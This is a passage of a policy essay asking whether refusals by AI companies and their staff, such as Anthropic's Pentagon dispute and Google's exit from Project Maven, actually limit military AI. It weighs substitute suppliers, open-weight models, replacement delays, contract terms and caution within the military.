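Of the four labs that won Pentagon contracts in 2025, only Anthropic refused the new terms. This is weak evidence that punishment deterred the others. If each lab had decided independently, with a 50 percent chance of refusing, there would still have been about a 31 percent chance that at most one refused.

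The formula also leaves out time. A company counts toward n only if the military can use its model now, and in February 2026 n was 1 for frontier models on classified networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) quotes a defense official who explained that Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud program. According to EconoTimes, Google had announced in May 2025 that government customers could use Gemini at the secret and top secret levels, so evidently a model could be approved for installation without anyone using it. A single refusal can hurt the military badly while n is 1, but only until other suppliers are ready.

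### Project Maven after Google

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven after the 2018 staff protest has had the longest time to show its effects. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner ever since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Many other companies have contributed, and Wikipedia's *Project Maven* lists at least 21, including Amazon, Microsoft and ECS Federal, the contractor through which Google had worked on the project.

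The program has grown a great deal without Google. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS also reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before it existed.

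In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the Pentagon's budget. By then every regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for 2027 to develop Maven and a related system for managing battles.

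Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven, though it may have slowed the project. Google's engineers were among the best at computer vision, and five years passed between the company's announcement and the first of those exercises. But Google kept working on Maven until its contract ended in March 2019, so its successors had time to prepare. Nobody has published a comparison with what Google might have built, but the later results make lasting damage seem unlikely.

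The other refusals did not clearly end a military use of AI either. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, but the unit could look for another provider. When Google left the drone swarm contest, the Pentagon had one fewer competitor to choose from.

### Who took Anthropic's place

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use." The agreements cover two security levels, one for secret data and a stricter one for top secret and other highly sensitive material. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight already had permission to operate at those levels, and the Pentagon did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions.

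Eight companies signed, but that doesn't make them all substitutes for Claude. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are frontier labs that had held the 2025 contracts. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, whose computers run other companies' models as well as their own. If q is 0.5 for each of the three labs, the chance that all of them refuse is 12.5 percent, about 30 times as high as for eight independent suppliers. The list can't be used to estimate q because it includes only companies that said yes.

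The agreements still leave the Pentagon much less dependent on any one company. Michael told CNBC that the department had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," and that this partner had not wanted to work the way the department wanted. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, thought that Anthropic had "paved the way" for the others by being first onto the classified networks, which would mean that the company with the firmest limits helped make itself replaceable.

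Some much smaller companies gained too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes a rush of interest from generals and investors in firms such as Smack Technologies, which has 19 employees. Smack had already delivered a prototype to the Marine Corps that shortens months of operational planning, and its contract for that work sped up after the dispute. EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, then signed it within weeks. Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, had "a sneaky suspicion" that the dispute was connected but said he couldn't prove it.

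The companies have an obvious interest in telling investors that generals are contacting them. Nineteen people also could not train a replacement for Claude, but they could take over a particular job, such as planning an operation. A frontier lab's refusal may therefore matter less for specialized tasks than the small number of frontier labs suggests.

### Models that no supplier can withdraw

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so others can download and run the model themselves. Once the Pentagon has a copy, the developer cannot take it back, so staff resignations and petitions can affect only later versions.

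In the formula, a good enough open-weight model counts as a supplier with a q of zero, so the chance that every supplier refuses is also zero, however strongly staff at other companies object. A refusal by all the frontier labs could still hurt the military, but only by the gap between the labs' models and the best open model it was willing to use. That gap would grow if developers stopped releasing new open models.

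The Pentagon has begun to prepare for this. Michael said working with open-source suppliers was a new effort for the department and that he wanted "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary," DefenseScoop reported. One of the eight companies, the start-up Reflection, makes open-source AI, according to DW. The agreements do not show how much such models are used for classified work, or how well they perform.

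An open model still needs people to adapt it to military data, secure it and keep it running, but the Pentagon can hire them from any contractor and doesn't need the scientists who trained the model. A researcher who wants to keep a model out of military hands therefore has to object before the developer publishes the weights. After that, even a license that bans military use offers little protection, as Meta found with Llama.

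### Delay, cost and lower quality

A refusal that does not stop a use can still make the military wait, pay more or accept worse tools. Anthropic's leaders decided to refuse, but the Pentagon would have had to replace Claude in much the same way if the staff had forced them to. Several people predicted beforehand how long the replacement would take, so their predictions can be compared with the result.

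In February, Defense One's sources expected the military to wait three months or longer for a comparable tool on classified networks, and said a full replacement could take a year or more. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

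A source close to Palantir called installing another model "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the new model then needs security approval. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of its software because developers had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows.

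The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic's tools. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Palantir's work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, Reuters reported, but by then there was little left to remove. In early October, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). That was about a month later than President Trump had ordered, but well ahead of the most pessimistic forecasts.

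The armed forces had a frontier model throughout those seven months, because they kept using Claude during the war with Iran while they prepared its replacements. An overnight withdrawal would have done more harm, but Anthropic had promised to help them switch.

Part of the delay came from people inside the government who wanted to keep Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that some staff there were "slow-rolling" its removal because they were still using it to automate their work. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same and wait for a settlement. Their reluctance gave Anthropic some extra time, but they were trying to keep a tool they liked rather than opposing military AI.

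Nobody has published the total cost of the switch, but Saunders called it "substantial," and Palantir had to pay engineers to redo finished work. The Pentagon might have spent some of the money anyway. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic," since any company could fall behind its rivals. More suppliers could also eventually lower prices.

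Quality fell at first for some users. One official told Air Force Times that staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. A contractor considered Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was claiming that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the failed negotiations, so he had an incentive to praise the replacements.

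Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. Claude might have been nearly as frustrating under the same restrictions. Some suppliers' models also reached the portal late. In February, a defense official had expected more frontier models there before summer, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT arrived on August 31.

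Maven provides a rough upper limit on what the military could have lost without Claude. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Losing Claude without a replacement would have cut that speed by four-fifths. The number of strikes might have fallen much less, since American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran. The official's figures also measure only speed, not whether the system identified targets correctly.

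### Changes in terms and publicity

Refusal has had a clearer effect on contract terms, though not always the effect that objectors wanted. OpenAI replaced Anthropic and then, after protests from staff and customers, added limits on domestic surveillance that the first version of the contract lacked. These limits cover only intentional surveillance, so Scientific American is too generous in describing them as the very guardrails Anthropic had wanted.

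Taken together, the suppliers' terms moved toward the Pentagon's position. Before the dispute, the only frontier lab on the classified networks had firm bans on two uses. Several labs are now on those networks under terms that generally allow any lawful use. Some of this would have happened without Anthropic's refusal, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" term in January. But the refusal gave officials a reason to bring in other labs quickly, on terms the officials preferred.

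The effect of staff resistance with the best evidence is publicity. Few people outside the Pentagon had heard of Project Maven until Google's staff objected to it. The dispute with Anthropic produced sworn statements, a long court ruling and questions from senators, from which the public learned far more about military use of language models than either side had volunteered.

Publicity can also lead to more secrecy. According to Lawfare, Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the 2018 controversy. The timing does not prove that the protest caused the exemption, but officials would have had reason to want one after a newspaper story led to the loss of a supplier. For years, reporters therefore had to rely on sources and leaks to follow the program.

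### Does refusal remove the most cautious people?

If cautious people refuse and others take their places, military AI may end up with fewer safeguards than if nobody had refused. This happened among companies when the Pentagon removed Anthropic, which had insisted on bans, and kept labs that accepted broader terms. The current suppliers may share Anthropic's doubts about the reliability of autonomous weapons, but their contracts give them less power to act on those doubts.

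There is much less evidence about individuals. When Andreas Kirsch left Google DeepMind, the company lost someone who would have argued for better oversight. But as far as is publicly known, neither he nor Sofia Liguori was working on a military project, so their departures weakened debate inside Google more than the testing of any weapon.

Objecting to military work is also different from being careful about it. An engineer who is happy to build air defenses may insist on months of testing because soldiers will depend on them. A pacifist may know nothing about how targeting software fails. No survey of AI staff appears to have measured whether objectors are more careful than their colleagues. Researchers could find out by showing both groups the same test results for a military system and asking whether it was ready for use.

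Replacing a supplier can create new risks. Kahn, who studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much, worried that operators who had learned Claude's typical mistakes would keep checking for those while the new model made different ones. The risk should fade as operators gain experience, but in this case some had to gain it during a war.

### Brakes inside the military

Officers have their own reasons to be careful. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, telling a 2026 conference that troops must "be very careful" about how they use AI in lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but only if people were confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend." Helen Toner, who leads CSET, said in the same article that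 the public often underestimates this caution. Commanders want their missions to succeed, so they also want to avoid hitting civilians or their own troops.

Like Anthropic in its argument about weapons, Bradley doubts that the technology is reliable enough. But he answers to Hegseth, who wants AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications." An officer has less freedom than a supplier to refuse a lawful order. Concern about accuracy also gives a commander no reason to oppose surveillance that works well.

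Unreliable technology has probably held back autonomous weapons more than any protest. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed experts from the Pentagon, Ukraine's forces, industry and universities. He found that the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. More capable models are too slow or need more power than a cheap drone can carry. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and disguising themselves as trees. In Ukraine, AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, but every system still needs at least one human pilot.

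Bureaucracy has also kept more autonomous weapons from the military than staff protests are known to have. In 2023, the Biden administration started the Replicator program to deliver "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were a main cause of the shortfall. The armed services controlled the money and insisted on existing contracting methods. They also chose the drones by committee, and many were a model that cost about $100,000 each.

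Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight categories, and none is specifically about objections from civilian engineers. However, he concentrates on drones, which are much harder to build and deploy than software. The military adopted GenAI.mil quickly, and it reached 1.7 million users in about nine months. The military's own barriers to adoption are therefore weakest where it buys general-purpose models, which staff at frontier labs make.

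These brakes hold back useful systems as well as dangerous ones. A slow purchasing process can delay a drone that protects a base as easily as one that attacks the wrong people, whereas an engineer can build the first and refuse to build the second. Steckler wants the Pentagon to speed up purchasing while keeping proper testing and human authority over the use of force, and warns that cutting its testing capacity could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use AI.

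He expects a total war against a rival such as China to remove most of the barriers, though not all the technical and industrial ones. Such a war would probably weaken staff resistance too. Most engineers in RAND's survey accepted the use of force to defend the United States and its allies, and some who now refuse to work on weapons might change their minds if those countries were under attack.
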